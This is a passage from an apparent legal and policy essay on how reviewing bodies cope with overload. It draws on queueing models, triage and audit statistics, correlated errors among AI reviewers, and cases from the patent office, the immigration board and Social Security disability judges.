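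Judges can still examine the written record and the reasons an agency gives, but that check works best when plausible reasons take effort to write. An AI system can now write reasons tailored to each file in seconds, so specific reasons are now weaker evidence that anyone thought about the case. An official who reads only a machine's summary might well satisfy the American rule, whereas European data protection law gives people some rights against decisions that a machine makes alone.

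### Approving a surveillance programme

In Section 702, Congress replaced individual orders with programme approval. Before 2007, the government generally needed an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for each foreigner whose messages it wanted to intercept from a cable or server inside the United States. Agencies complained that they had to prepare lengthy applications for foreigners abroad only because those people's email passed through American equipment. Since 2008, the court has instead reviewed the procedures for choosing such targets and for handling what the agencies collect.

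Programme review let the court oversee surveillance on a larger scale and examine a problem that no single application would have revealed. In 2011 the National Security Agency examined a random sample of about 50,000 internet transactions. The court concluded from the sample that the agency was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year, which the law did not allow. It found some of the procedures unlawful, and the agency changed them. A sampling audit works well for an error this common.

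There is no longer an outside decision on each target. Government reviewers have generally put the error rate for choosing targets well below 1%. Even a 0.5% error rate across the roughly 350,000 targets in 2025 would mean about 1,750 mistakes, and the people affected would rarely find out.

The compliance record is worse for what happens after collection. FBI agents may search the collected messages for Americans' names without an individual court order if they expect to find foreign intelligence. They could also search purely for evidence of a crime until 2024, when Congress banned such searches with narrow exceptions. According to a court opinion made public in 2023, the FBI had broken the rules in more than 278,000 searches over several years, including searches on protesters and political donors. The court still approved the programme again. It may have been right, because the FBI had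 by then changed its system and training. But refusing to approve a whole programme would end the lawful surveillance along with the abuses.

One of those changes was a simple one to the FBI's search tool, which used to include Section 702 messages by default. Since 2021, agents have had to choose to include them. Searches for Americans fell from about three million in 2021 to about 120,000 in 2022. A single cyber investigation accounted for more than half of the 2021 searches, so the new default explains only part of the fall. But a court examining searches one at a time would probably not have noticed that the default was a problem.

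### Sampling and settling Medicare claims

Medicare, the American health insurance programme mainly for older people, can replace individual decisions with a statistical estimate instead of a general rule. When it suspects that a clinic has billed too much, its contractors can examine a random sample of the clinic's claims and extrapolate to the rest. A federal appeals court upheld this practice in 1991 in *Chaves County Home Health Service v. Sullivan*. The clinic can dispute both the decisions on sampled claims and the statistics.

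Suppose a clinic has submitted *N* = 10,000 claims and a reviewer examines *n* = 100 of them. The average overpayment is $50 and the standard deviation is $100. The best estimate of the total is $500,000, but Medicare usually demands the lower end of a confidence interval, roughly

*N* × (average − 1.28 × standard deviation / √*n*),

which here is $372,000. The clinic gets most of the benefit of the doubt, and the reviewer has done a hundredth of the work.

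This hundredfold saving depends on all the claims belonging to one clinic, so that it matters little to the clinic if the estimate is too high for one claim and too low for another. Errors about different patients' treatment, or about different software flaws, do not cancel out. In 2003, Congress also barred contractors from extrapolating unless a provider has a sustained or high level of payment error, or an effort to teach it the rules has failed.

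Bulk settlement gives up more, because it closes cases without deciding them. By 2015 nearly 900,000 appeals were waiting for Medicare's administrative law judges, who by law normally have 90 days to decide each one. In 2014 Medicare had offered hospitals 68% of the disputed amount on a large class of refused claims if they dropped their appeals. The offer settled more than 300,000 claims. Hospitals were paid years sooner, and judges could turn to other cases.

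The settlement paid the same 68% whether or not the treatment had been justified, so as a way of deciding claims it was no better than a rubber stamp. A hospital that expected to win 40% of its appeals had good reason to accept, while one that expected to win 90% might hold out. The settlement therefore probably overpaid some of the weakest claims. It was defensible because hospitals could refuse it and only money was at stake. An agency deciding whether to approve a dangerous model could not sensibly settle on a percentage in this way.

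### Accuracy as a management problem

In the early 1970s, Mashaw studied agencies that decided huge numbers of benefits claims. He thought lawyers were wrong to look to hearings and appeals for fairness. He found that these worked only for claimants who knew the rules and could argue, and most could not. Marcus and colleagues cite a 1965 study in which only two of several hundred people who had been denied welfare knew enough about hearings to use one.

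Mashaw's alternative, as Marcus and colleagues describe it, was to make the agency responsible for getting decisions right. It would set standards for accuracy, speed and fairness, audit its decisions continually, and use the results to retrain staff or move them to where errors kept recurring. In 1975, Judge Henry Friendly proposed a different remedy, in which the official in charge of a hearing would gather the facts instead of waiting for two sides to present them. That would help in a review where nobody argues the other side, but an overloaded body lacks the extra time each case would take.

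Courts have adopted many of Mashaw's methods out of necessity. Engstrom, Marcus and Setzer, in *Managerial Courts*, describe how a Miami court responded when foreclosure filings rose from about 9,500 to more than 121,000 after the 2008 financial crisis. The presiding judge concluded that the court could not "judge our way out", so it hired case managers to screen files and flag problems on a cover sheet for the judge, wrote a 53-page guide with checklists, and sent many disputes to mediation. Justice Lewis Powell had warned in 1982 that this sort of bureaucracy would lead to "wholesale justice". Engstrom and colleagues think some of the new methods may violate due process and others may be constitutionally required.

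Marcus and colleagues develop the second half of that claim in *The New Due Process*, due out in 2027. They argue that due process also requires a court to design its system so that the relevant facts come out, and to keep checking for errors. Their best legal support is *Turner v. Rogers* (2011), in which a father was jailed for a year over unpaid child support. He had no lawyer, and the judge never established whether he could pay. The Supreme Court refused to require a lawyer, but it found the hearing unlawful because nothing adequate took the lawyer's place. The safeguards the Court listed included telling the father that his ability to pay was the central issue and giving him a form to set out his finances. A court has to write such a form before any particular case arrives, as part of designing its system.

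Marcus and colleagues concede that no court has used *Turner* to impose new duties of this kind outside child support. But under their theory, cheap automation could increase the amount of checking the law requires. The Los Angeles court receives about 30,000 requests a year for judgments against debtors who never appeared in court. Staff lawyers check the creditors' paperwork, but they have only a few minutes for each file and miss errors. Since the summer of 2026, the court has been introducing an AI tool for the same job. If the tool proves accurate and nearly free, Marcus and colleagues argue, the *Mathews* balance should make such checks compulsory, at least where state law already requires judges to examine the evidence.

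The main objection to management is that it improves average accuracy without protecting individuals. An agency could raise its accuracy from 90% to 95% by a method that stops listening to claimants, and the people in the 5% it still got wrong would have no one to tell. Better forms can have a milder version of this effect, because they leave people less freedom to tell their own story. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller made a related point in 1960. He thought officials tend to assume that each case is just like the previous one, and that the best cure is to hear two sides argue.

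Marcus and colleagues accept much of this. They would keep a hearing before a neutral official for everyone who stands to lose liberty or property, and add management measures such as audits. They also note that a hearing nobody can use does little for dignity. Their proposal is a good one for benefits and debt cases, but it keeps the most expensive part of the old system, so it cannot increase capacity a hundredfold unless most people never ask for the hearing. It also assumes that audits improve decisions. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues tested a quality-review programme at the veterans' appeals board and found that it did not improve decisions.

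### Reviews with no claimant

Nearly all of this law applies only when the government takes something from a person. When a government keeps a software flaw secret, the direct harm usually comes from others who find and exploit it. The Supreme Court held in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) that due process generally does not oblige the state to protect people from private violence, and a court would probably treat private hackers similarly. Users would also struggle to show standing to sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702 and lost because they could not show that the government was intercepting their messages or certainly would. Someone who does not know that a flaw exists would have an even weaker claim to standing.

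In model approvals, the law adds to developers' existing advantage. If a binding review stops a release, the developer can plausibly demand notice, reasons and a chance to reply because its business interests are at stake. Members of the public who think an approval was too lenient must first show that it injures them in particular. An agency worried about lawsuits therefore has more reason to fear wrongly refusing a model than wrongly approving one.

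Under *Bi-Metallic*, the Constitution would seldom require individual hearings about the content of a general rule for a whole class of flaws or models. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires federal agencies to publish a proposed rule and take comments, but it exempts military and foreign affairs functions, which could cover much of an equities review. Secrecy undermines Holmes's justification for not requiring hearings, because voters cannot punish officials for a rule they have never seen. A government could partly fix this by publishing the rule while keeping the individual flaws secret.

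Of the arrangements described here, Section 702 is the easiest to extend to a review with no claimant, because the surveillance court doesn't have to wait for an injured person to sue. Congress could give a court or another independent body the same job for equities reviews: approve the procedures, commission sampling audits and receive reports of violations. Congress could also order the management methods Mashaw wanted, without waiting for judges to rule that the due process clauses require them. The reviewing body would need its own access to the files, since under Section 702 the court learns of most violations from the agencies that committed them or from the Justice Department.

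## What mathematical models predict for an overloaded reviewer

A legislature can give a review body independence and full access to the files, but that does not give its reviewers more hours. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, predicts what happens when cases outgrow those hours. In its simplest model of a single reviewer, the average time from a case's arrival to its decision is

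1 / (*μ* − *λ*),

where *μ* is the number of cases the reviewer can decide in a week and *λ* is the number that arrive. Take an invented agency whose reviewer can decide 10 cases a week. If 8 arrive each week, a decision takes half a week on average. If 9.5 arrive, it takes two weeks, so a 19% rise in arrivals quadruples the delay. At 10 or more, the queue grows without limit.

The delay rises steeply because cases arrive unevenly. In a quiet week the reviewer runs out of work, and she can't save the spare hours for a busy one. The formula assumes that cases arrive at random around a steady average, that review times also vary at random (many short, a few long), and that one reviewer takes the cases in order. It also assumes nobody withdraws a case and the reviewer never hurries. AI-found flaws may well arrive in large batches, since one scan can produce hundreds, which would make delays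 longer than the formula predicts.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula to ask whether AI assistance shortens the queue. In their model an AI system drafts the work, a person checks it, and errors that slip through come back later as extra work. The average wait before a reviewer starts on a case is

*ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *c*²) / 2 × *m*,

where *m* is the average human time per case, *ρ* is the share of the reviewers' time already in use, and *c*² measures how much the time per case varies. In one of their illustrations, AI cuts the average from 1 hour to 0.85 but makes the times much less predictable, because a few cases return for long repairs. When five cases arrive every ten hours, the formula gives a wait of 0.71 hours with AI and 0.55 without it. When nine arrive, the wait is 3.1 hours with AI and almost 5 without. So this kind of help is worth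 most to reviewers who are nearly overloaded. But it raises the largest caseload they can handle by only 18%. To absorb a hundredfold rise, AI would have to remove 99% of the human time per case, including the repairs.

Hiring has a similar limit if the caseload keeps growing by some percentage every year. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, shows that multiplying capacity by *k* postpones the overload by

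ln *k* / ln(1 + *g*)

years, where *g* is the yearly growth of the workload. At 30% growth, doubling the staff buys 2.6 years, and permanently cutting the workload by 95% buys 11.4. Submissions to the National Vulnerability Database grew by about 29% a year between 2020 and 2025, before the surge of 2026. Slowing the growth works better, since halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left.

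Naito therefore proposes capping the work that a body admits for review, measured by countable features such as a file's length, and making submitters who exceed the cap wait. That could suit a patent office, but it suits an equities review badly because a flaw stays secret while it awaits a decision. For the software's users, the queue has the same effect as a decision not to disclose. The model also depends on the assumption that capacity grows more slowly than the workload, which might stop being true if machines could do the reviewing.

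### Why a careful reviewer stops reading

A reviewer can keep the queue short by spending less time on each case. Suppose an agency has ten reviewers who each work 1,500 hours a year, or 15,000 hours in all. They can spend 150 hours on each case if they get 100 cases a year, but only an hour and a half if they get 10,000.

Spreading the hours evenly is rarely the best policy, though. In *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013) modelled someone who classifies a stream of people by running imperfect tests on each while others wait. *Diagnostic Accuracy in Congested Environments* gives the example of a triage nurse deciding whether to order one more test, which would make the diagnosis more accurate but make everyone in the queue wait longer.

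A simplified case shows how this can produce a rubber stamp. All the figures are invented. A reviewer believes that 2% of incoming cases are dangerous, and approving a dangerous one does $1 million of harm. She can approve a case at once or spend a day on a test that would expose 80% of the dangerous ones. The test prevents

2% × 80% × $1,000,000 = $16,000

of harm on average. It also delays every case in the queue by a day, at a cost of $500 each. With 10 cases in the queue the delay costs $5,000, so she should run the test. With 50 it costs $25,000, and she should approve the case without testing it. Above 32 cases, the best policy is to approve everything on the strength of what she believed before opening the file. Her decisions then no longer depend on the facts of the case, even though she is neither lazy nor dishonest.

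The full model allows a series of tests. After each result the reviewer updates her estimate of the danger, and she keeps testing until the estimate leaves a certain range and she is sure enough to decide. Alizamir and colleagues found that this range should narrow as the queue grows. With a short queue, she might keep testing while the estimate is between 0.5% and 60%, and with a long one only between 5% and 30% (again invented figures). A case that starts at 2% would then be tested when the queue is short but decided without tests when it is long.

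Their model also has the less obvious implication that a busy reviewer should sometimes decide against the test results, because one worrying result may not outweigh a strong initial belief that a case is harmless, and she has no time for the next test that might. The range also narrows when cases are harder to call in advance, presumably because the waiting cases will need long examinations too. All these effects disappear when there is no queue. In a follow-up model, *Search Under Accumulated Pressure*, early in an investigation the decision-maker clears some of the waiting cases without examining them, and later she gives up on the investigation itself. The backlog she will tolerate shrinks during the early and late stages of an investigation but grows in the middle.

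People follow this policy only roughly. In the laboratory experiments of *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, participants stopped testing too soon when the queue was short and too late when it was long. They were less accurate than they could have been and caused more delay. An overloaded official may therefore keep reading longer than is optimal in the model, and so add to the backlog.

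Bartolucci and Vivo reach a similar result for people who check AI output. Their reviewer glances at a draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and checks it only if that chance exceeds

*θ* / (*κ* × *K*),

where *θ* is the cost of the reviewer's time, which rises with the queue, *κ* is how quickly checking removes errors, and *K* is the harm from an error that gets through. In their example, risky drafts become more common, the queue lengthens, and the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%. The reviewer then passes drafts unchecked that have nearly a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

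Under the same formula, a very large harm *K* could prevent this, because the threshold is then low and checking continues even in a long queue. In the simplified case, raising the harm from $1 million to $100 million increases the number of cases at which checking stops from 32 to 3,200. But an official may not feel all of that harm, because the people exposed by a bad decision can seldom complain. The official would then act as if *K* were small and start approving unread files much too early.

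### Sorting cases, and submitters who adapt

Triage is meant to give dangerous cases more of the reviewers' time. Suppose an agency has enough reviewers to spend an hour and a half on each of its 10,000 cases, 100 of which are dangerous. A machine sorts the cases, flagging 95% of the dangerous ones (its sensitivity) and correctly leaving 95% of the harmless ones unflagged (its specificity). It flags 590 cases, of which 95 are dangerous and 495 harmless, and misses five dangerous ones. If reviewers examine only the flagged cases, they can spend 25 hours on each.

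The result depends heavily on how common danger is, even if the sorter stays equally good:

| Dangerous cases in 10,000 | Cases flagged | Dangerous cases among those flagged | Dangerous cases missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 509 | 9.5 (2%) | 0.5 |
| 100 | 590 | 95 (16%) | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1,400 | 950 (68%) | 50 |

When dangerous cases are rare, nearly all of the sorter's flags are false alarms. Reviewers who learn this have good reason to expect the next flag to be false, and people tend to overlook rare targets anyway. As dangerous cases become more common, a larger share of the flags are correct, but the sorter also misses more dangerous cases. An agency that tested its sorter on a collection in which half the cases were dangerous could therefore badly misjudge how it will perform on the real caseload.

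A less drastic kind of sorting changes only the order of the queue. *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023) models hospital software that flags suspicious scans so that radiologists read them first. In the one-reviewer agency with 9.5 cases a week, putting a flagged 6% first would cut their average wait before review from 1.9 weeks to 0.1, while the average for the rest would rise to 2.0. That trade is well worth making as long as the reviewer eventually reaches every case. Once cases arrive faster than the reviewer can handle them, the unflagged queue grows without limit, and it includes the dangerous cases that the software missed.

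Submitters can also learn what the sorter looks for. According to *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), good writing used to be a useful sign that someone had analysed a software flaw carefully, but now anyone can generate a report that follows all the conventions. Suppose the people behind dangerous cases adapt to the hypothetical sorter, and its sensitivity falls from 95% to 60%. It would then miss 40 dangerous cases instead of five, but the number it flags would fall only slightly, from 590 to 555. Officials who look only at flagged cases could easily mistake that drop for good news.

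Submitters' adaptation can also help the reviewer. *Time Sensitive Operations* models security screening in which some people leave the queue because they think the screening is too risky for them. A strict sorter might similarly deter some dangerous submissions. This works only if submitters lose something when they are caught, and an AI system that can resubmit a reworded report a thousand times loses very little.

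### What a random audit can find

The way to catch a failing sorter is to re-examine some of the cases it did not flag. If a share *p* of decisions is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one wrong decision is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 2% of decisions are wrong, a sample of 149 chosen at random has a 95% chance of including at least one error. The sample needed barely grows with volume, from 138 for a thousand decisions to 149 for a million. An auditor who re-examines 149 decisions and finds no error can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 2% of the total are wrong. But 2% of a million is 20,000 wrong decisions, and the sample doesn't show how serious the worst of them could be.

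A sample of 149 would almost certainly miss a single catastrophic decision among 10,000. To have a 95% chance of including it, the auditor would have to re-examine 9,500 of the cases. The adapted sorter missed 40 cases, which are among the 9,445 it left unflagged, and 149 random checks of that group have about a 47% chance of including at least one of them.

Engineers met the same limit in software testing long ago. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concluded that statistical testing can't establish that software is reliable enough for lives to depend on it. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one decision in a million is catastrophic takes about three million checks without a failure. Auditors can do better by sampling more heavily where an error would do the most harm, if they can tell in advance where that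 is.

### The same 15,000 hours spent in different ways

The approaches are easier to compare on one caseload. The invented agency again has 15,000 hours and 10,000 cases, 100 of them dangerous. Following the shape that Bartolucci and Vivo assume, each extra hour of review catches less than the one before, so that *r* hours catch a dangerous case with probability

1 − *e*^(−*r*/10).

Ten hours then catch 63% of dangerous cases and 25 hours catch 92%. Reviewers never stop a harmless case by mistake.

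A general rule takes no reviewer time per case. Suppose one rule stops 200 cases in a suspect class, 50 of which are dangerous. It wrongly stops 150 harmless cases and lets 50 other dangerous ones through, and these 200 errors make up 2% of its decisions. The agency can then spend its hours on 149 audits of about 100 hours each.

| Approach | Dangerous cases caught (of 100) | Harmless cases stopped (of 9,900) |
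| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 hours on every case | 14 | 0 |
| 25 hours on each of 590 flagged cases | 88 | 0 |
| Rule for a suspect class, with 149 audits | about 51 | about 148 |
| Rule that stops every case | 100 | 9,900 |

Sorting does best here unless stopping harmless cases does little harm. The thin review would match it only if dangerous cases were so easy to recognise that half an hour of reading caught 63% of them. The rule with audits looks poor, and the audits have only a 53% chance of including at least one dangerous case that the rule let through. But an audit that finds such a case may show what is wrong with the rule, and improving the rule corrects every similar decision at once, while a reviewer's correction affects only one file.

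The order changes if the caseload grows another hundredfold, to a million, with the same staff. The sorter flags 59,000 cases, and reviewers have 15 minutes for each. They catch about 2% of the dangerous cases instead of 88%. The rule still catches about half, and 149 audits still measure its error rate as well as before, but it lets through 5,000 dangerous cases instead of 50. Sorting gives reviewers 17 times as long per case, which doesn't make up for a hundredfold increase in cases. Giving them more time would require a sorter with far fewer false alarms, and even with none, they would still have 10,000 dangerous cases to review.

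A company that fixes all its flaws without debating them is following the rule that stops every case. That rule is the best one if almost nothing is lost by stopping a harmless case. An intelligence agency that sees value in keeping certain flaws secret would consider the loss much greater, and so would a developer whose safe model the government held back.

### When machines check machines

All of these limits come from scarce human hours, so the obvious solution is to have machines do the reviewing as well. They could give every case as much time as it needs. Their usefulness would then depend on whether they make the same mistakes as the machines that made the findings.

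If two machines are each wrong with probability *p*, and the correlation between their errors is *r*, both are wrong with probability

*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

If two reviewers each miss 8 of every 100 dangerous cases and their errors are independent, both will miss the same case less than once in 100. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both will miss almost 5 in 100, so the second reviewer catches only about 40% of the dangerous cases the first one missed.

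The 8% is invented, but the correlation is not. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI models to judge which of two responses was better. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91–93% of the time, with an average error correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges:

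*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*).

A panel of ten judges, made up of five weaker models each prompted in two ways, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and carried about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. At a correlation of 0.56, even an unlimited number of judges would carry no more evidence than 1.8 independent ones. These figures measure evidence, not accuracy, and a majority of the three leading models was still right 93% of the time. The correlation could also differ for software flaws.

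Better models don't seem to solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance, and more accurate models had more similar errors. Models grading other models tended to overrate weaker ones, because they marked an answer as correct if they would have made the same mistake. Changing the type of judge may not help much either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between two types.

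People working separately also make the same mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 AI-written programs in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. In a million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Review criteria such as "severe harm" are vaguer than a program specification, so machines that apply them may well make the same mistakes.

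Checking still helped when Ron and colleagues let groups of three programs vote, cutting average failures from 387 to 131 in a million. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that voting among three or five AI-written programs achieved a bit over 40% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and less than 30% when one model had written them all.

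Mixing reviewers is therefore sensible. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in AI-written code and documents. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. This is weak evidence for mixing models, because two reviews by the other model did about as well as the mixture and some of the records were unreliable. The evidence for mixing people and machines is stronger. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated comments on 82 research papers, and about a quarter of the AI reviewers' points were unlike any that a human reviewer raised.

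The clearest example of shared error comes from *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026), which used teams of AI agents to find software flaws and try to refute them. Ten reviewing agents unanimously confirmed a serious flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, but a single test on the actual software showed that the flaw did not exist. The agents also unanimously rejected a real flaw in another library. Agarwal's system now requires a practical test before it reports a security flaw.

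A practical test largely avoids the problem, because whether the software crashes doesn't depend on the models' judgments. Machines can therefore probably take over much of the work of confirming that flaws exist. No such test can settle whether a government should disclose a flaw or whether a model is safe enough to release. For these judgments, Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring the machines' shared mistakes on a small set of examples with trusted answers. People would have to supply those answers, and a small set is unlikely to contain the rare catastrophic case.

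## What happened when adjudicators had too many cases

Several large American agencies have had more cases than their staff could examine properly. At some of them, a rule change or a random draw gave some cases more attention than others, which allows a rough check on the mathematical models. None of these agencies faced a hundredfold rise in cases, but much smaller pressures changed their decisions, and not always in the same direction.

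### Patent examiners who lose time when promoted

A patent examiner has to decide whether an invention is new, useful and not obvious from what people already knew. That means searching earlier patents and publications, known as the prior art. The average American examiner spends only eighteen hours on an application, according to *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2019).

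The US Patent and Trademark Office gives examiners less time per application as they are promoted. For an application in artificial intelligence, an examiner at grade GS-7 gets 45.1 hours and one at GS-14 gets 23.4. For simple tools, the allowance falls from 19.7 hours to 10.2. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these promotions to measure what happens when a reviewer has less time. They followed about 9,000 examiners through 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 onward and decided by July 2012.

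Simply comparing senior examiners with junior ones would have been misleading, because people who like granting patents might stay longer or win promotion more often. So they compared each examiner with the same examiner at other grades. In simplified form, they estimated

chance of a grant = examiner effect + year effect + grade effect.

The first two terms serve the same purpose as the firm and month effects in Mosk's comparison of software vendors. Supervisors mostly assign applications at random within a technical field, so a promoted examiner shouldn't get better inventions to review.

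| Measure | Average | Change from GS-7 to GS-14 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applications granted | 68% | up 9 to 19 points |
| Cited prior art that came from the examiner | 55% | down 4 points |
| Obviousness as a share of rejections | 45% | down 4 points |
| Patents renewed after four years | 89% | down 22 points |
| Patents renewed after eight years | 72% | down 42 points |

Grants rose each time examiners were promoted. Examiners also seem to have searched less, and they relied less on obviousness, which is usually the most time-consuming ground for refusing a patent. Renewals fell, and since owners have to pay to renew a patent, this suggests that many of the extra patents were worth little.

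A worthless patent can still be valid, though, and the rate at which later patents cite a patent, another common measure of value, ended up close to where it started. Later work by the same researchers, summarised on the law review site Jotwell, gives better evidence of mistakes. The extra patents seemed to involve more errors, judging by legal challenges in the United States and parallel applications abroad. Applicants refused by hurried examiners were no more likely to appeal than others. So the lost time seems to have led to wrongful grants without a noticeable rise in wrongful refusals.

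Lack of time is a more convincing explanation for the rise in grants than growing laziness. The grant rate of examiners who stayed at the same grade eventually fell, by about seven percentage points over roughly nine years at GS-14. It jumped only when examiners were promoted. The last two promotions also bring less supervision, which could explain some of the rise, but grant rates had already risen at earlier promotions, where formal supervision stayed the same. Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that supervisors may have informally relaxed their oversight before the last two promotions.

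This is the closest thing to a direct measurement of review turning into approval under time pressure. But examiners with half the time still refused a large share of applications, so they were not approving applications automatically. This evidence doesn't show what would happen if their time fell by 99%.

Giving examiners more time would probably pay for itself. The researchers estimated that doubling it would cost $660 million a year, save more than $900 million in legal and application costs, and lead to roughly 80,000 fewer patents. But more time may not be enough, because examiners can also reject applications without thinking. *What Litigators Can Teach the Patent Office About Pharmaceutical Patents* (2022) points to rejections that examiners had cut and pasted, and warns against assuming that they would use extra hours to work more thoroughly.

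### Faster immigration appeals

The Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the Justice Department, reviews immigration judges' decisions on deportation and asylum. In February 2002 it had almost 58,000 cases waiting, more than 13,000 of which had waited over three years. Three members traditionally decided each appeal, but in 1999 the board began letting one member uphold some straightforward decisions without writing an opinion. According to AILA, the immigration lawyers' association, independent auditors called this change an "unqualified success".

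Two months after that verdict, Attorney General John Ashcroft proposed going much further. From September 2002, a single board member decided most appeals, and many immigrants received a short standard order instead of reasons. Ashcroft also planned to cut the board from 23 members to 11. On 31 October, one member signed more than 50 decisions. The Los Angeles Times calculated in *Speedier Rate of Deportation Rulings Assailed* that this was nearly one every ten minutes if he worked nine hours without a break. Staff lawyers may have prepared those files carefully, so the signing rate alone doesn't show that nobody read them.

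The reform reduced the backlog, as intended. The Department of Justice reported that pending cases fell from 56,000 in August 2002 to about 28,000 in January 2006, even though more than 40,000 new appeals and other matters arrived each year.

Immigrants also won fewer of their appeals. A study by the law firm Dorsey & Whitney for the American Bar Association found that they won about one in four before the changes and about one in ten afterwards. Haste is a likely cause but not the only possible one. Ashcroft changed the board's membership at the same time and told it to defer to immigration judges' findings of fact instead of reconsidering them from scratch.

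Much of the work then moved from the board to the federal courts. Within a few years, immigrants went from challenging about 5% of the board's decisions there to about 25%. At 40,000 decisions a year, that would be an increase from 2,000 court cases to 10,000. Some immigrants may have appealed mainly to delay deportation, so the number of appeals is a poor guide to the number of mistakes.

The department argued that the quality of the board's decisions had not fallen, because the courts were upholding and reversing them at much the same rates as before. But if the reversal rate stays the same while the number of challenges rises fivefold, the courts are finding five times as many bad decisions. Some courts were also reversing the board far more often than usual. In *Benslimane v. Gonzales* (2005), Judge Richard Posner wrote that the federal appeals court in Chicago had reversed the board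 wholly or partly in 40% of 136 cases over the previous year, compared with 18% of other civil cases that the government was defending.

Legal challenges to the procedure itself mostly failed. In *Denko v. INS*, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held that the board could constitutionally uphold a decision without an opinion. The court could still review the immigration judge's reasons. But this arrangement works badly when those reasons are thin. In another case, an immigration judge ruled that a refugee named Smriko had lost his protection from deportation when he became a permanent resident. The judge cited no precedent, and the board upheld the ruling without addressing the question, so the Third Circuit sent the case back.

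Smriko reached a court, but many immigrants can't afford to, don't know how, or face the kind of decision that federal courts can't review. A review body can therefore leave another institution to deal with some of its mistakes, while the people harmed by the rest have no way to challenge them.

### Immigration judges and their law clerks

The immigration judges below the board are overloaded too, and their decisions vary widely. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, reported that a Colombian seeking asylum in Miami had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. Differences between the cases could hardly explain a gap that wide, but overload alone can't explain it either, since both judges worked in the same court.

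In an analysis of more than 1.5 million deportation cases and 32,000 personnel records, giving an immigration judge one law clerk lowered the likelihood of a removal order by 5.2 percentage points and raised the likelihood of asylum by 4.4 points. The clerk had a larger effect than the judge's previous career or which president's administration had appointed the judge.

A clerk can research the law and read evidence that the judge has no time for. Since the facts of a claim don't depend on whether the judge has a clerk, some people probably lost their cases because the judge lacked help. The figures suggest that scarce staff time pushes these courts towards refusal, the opposite of what happened at the patent office, though they can't prove that every additional grant was correct.

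In 2026 the Justice Department began processing immigrants in much larger batches. Immigration cases normally start with a short scheduling hearing, for which a court may summon two dozen people at once. Balls & Strikes (2026), a legal commentary site that strongly opposes the policy, reported that hearings for 100 people or more before a single judge were spreading. The researcher Austin Kocher counted 16 such hearings in the first four months of the year, 25 in May and 153 in June. The median notice of a scheduling hearing fell from 158 days in April to 42 in June.

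People who miss a hearing are very likely to receive a deportation order. The non-profit group bklg counted 20,763 such orders in June from hearings with at least 70 people and no more than 45 days' notice. That figure doesn't show how many of these people would have missed an ordinary hearing too. But for those who missed theirs because the notice was too short, the outcome depended on the court's schedule rather than on whether they had a right to stay.

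### Social Security judges who approved almost everyone

When a disability claimant appeals, an administrative law judge at the Social Security Administration (SSA) decides the case afresh. In the early 1970s each judge closed between 114 and 144 cases a year, according to testimony by Lubbers, an administrative law specialist. By 2010 the agency's benchmark was 500 to 700. *Oversight of ALJ Workload Trends*, a report by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, found that one judge closed 3,620 cases that year. In a 2,000-hour working year, that is about 33 minutes a case, and a case file can contain thousands of records.

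Congress became suspicious of judges who were both very fast and very generous. In response, the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with Both High Dispositions and High Allowance Rates* (2014) identified 44 judges who had each closed at least 700 cases and approved at least 85% in two separate years between 2007 and 2013. Together, they had approved about 180,000 claims.

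Auditors drew 275 of those approvals at random. They thought the judge had properly justified the decision in only 31, could not find key records for 28, and sent the other 216 to the agency's own quality reviewers. Those reviewers were less severe and would have left 88 unchanged, sent 108 back to the judge, reversed five, and made smaller changes to the rest.

The inspector general estimated from this that 38 of the 275 claims, or 14%, should have been denied. Over seven years, that came to about 24,900 wrongful approvals costing about $2 billion. But reviewers had found against only five of the 38. Another 29 came from assuming that judges would deny 27% of the returned cases, as they had in an earlier review, and the last four came from assuming that the missing files were no better than the others.

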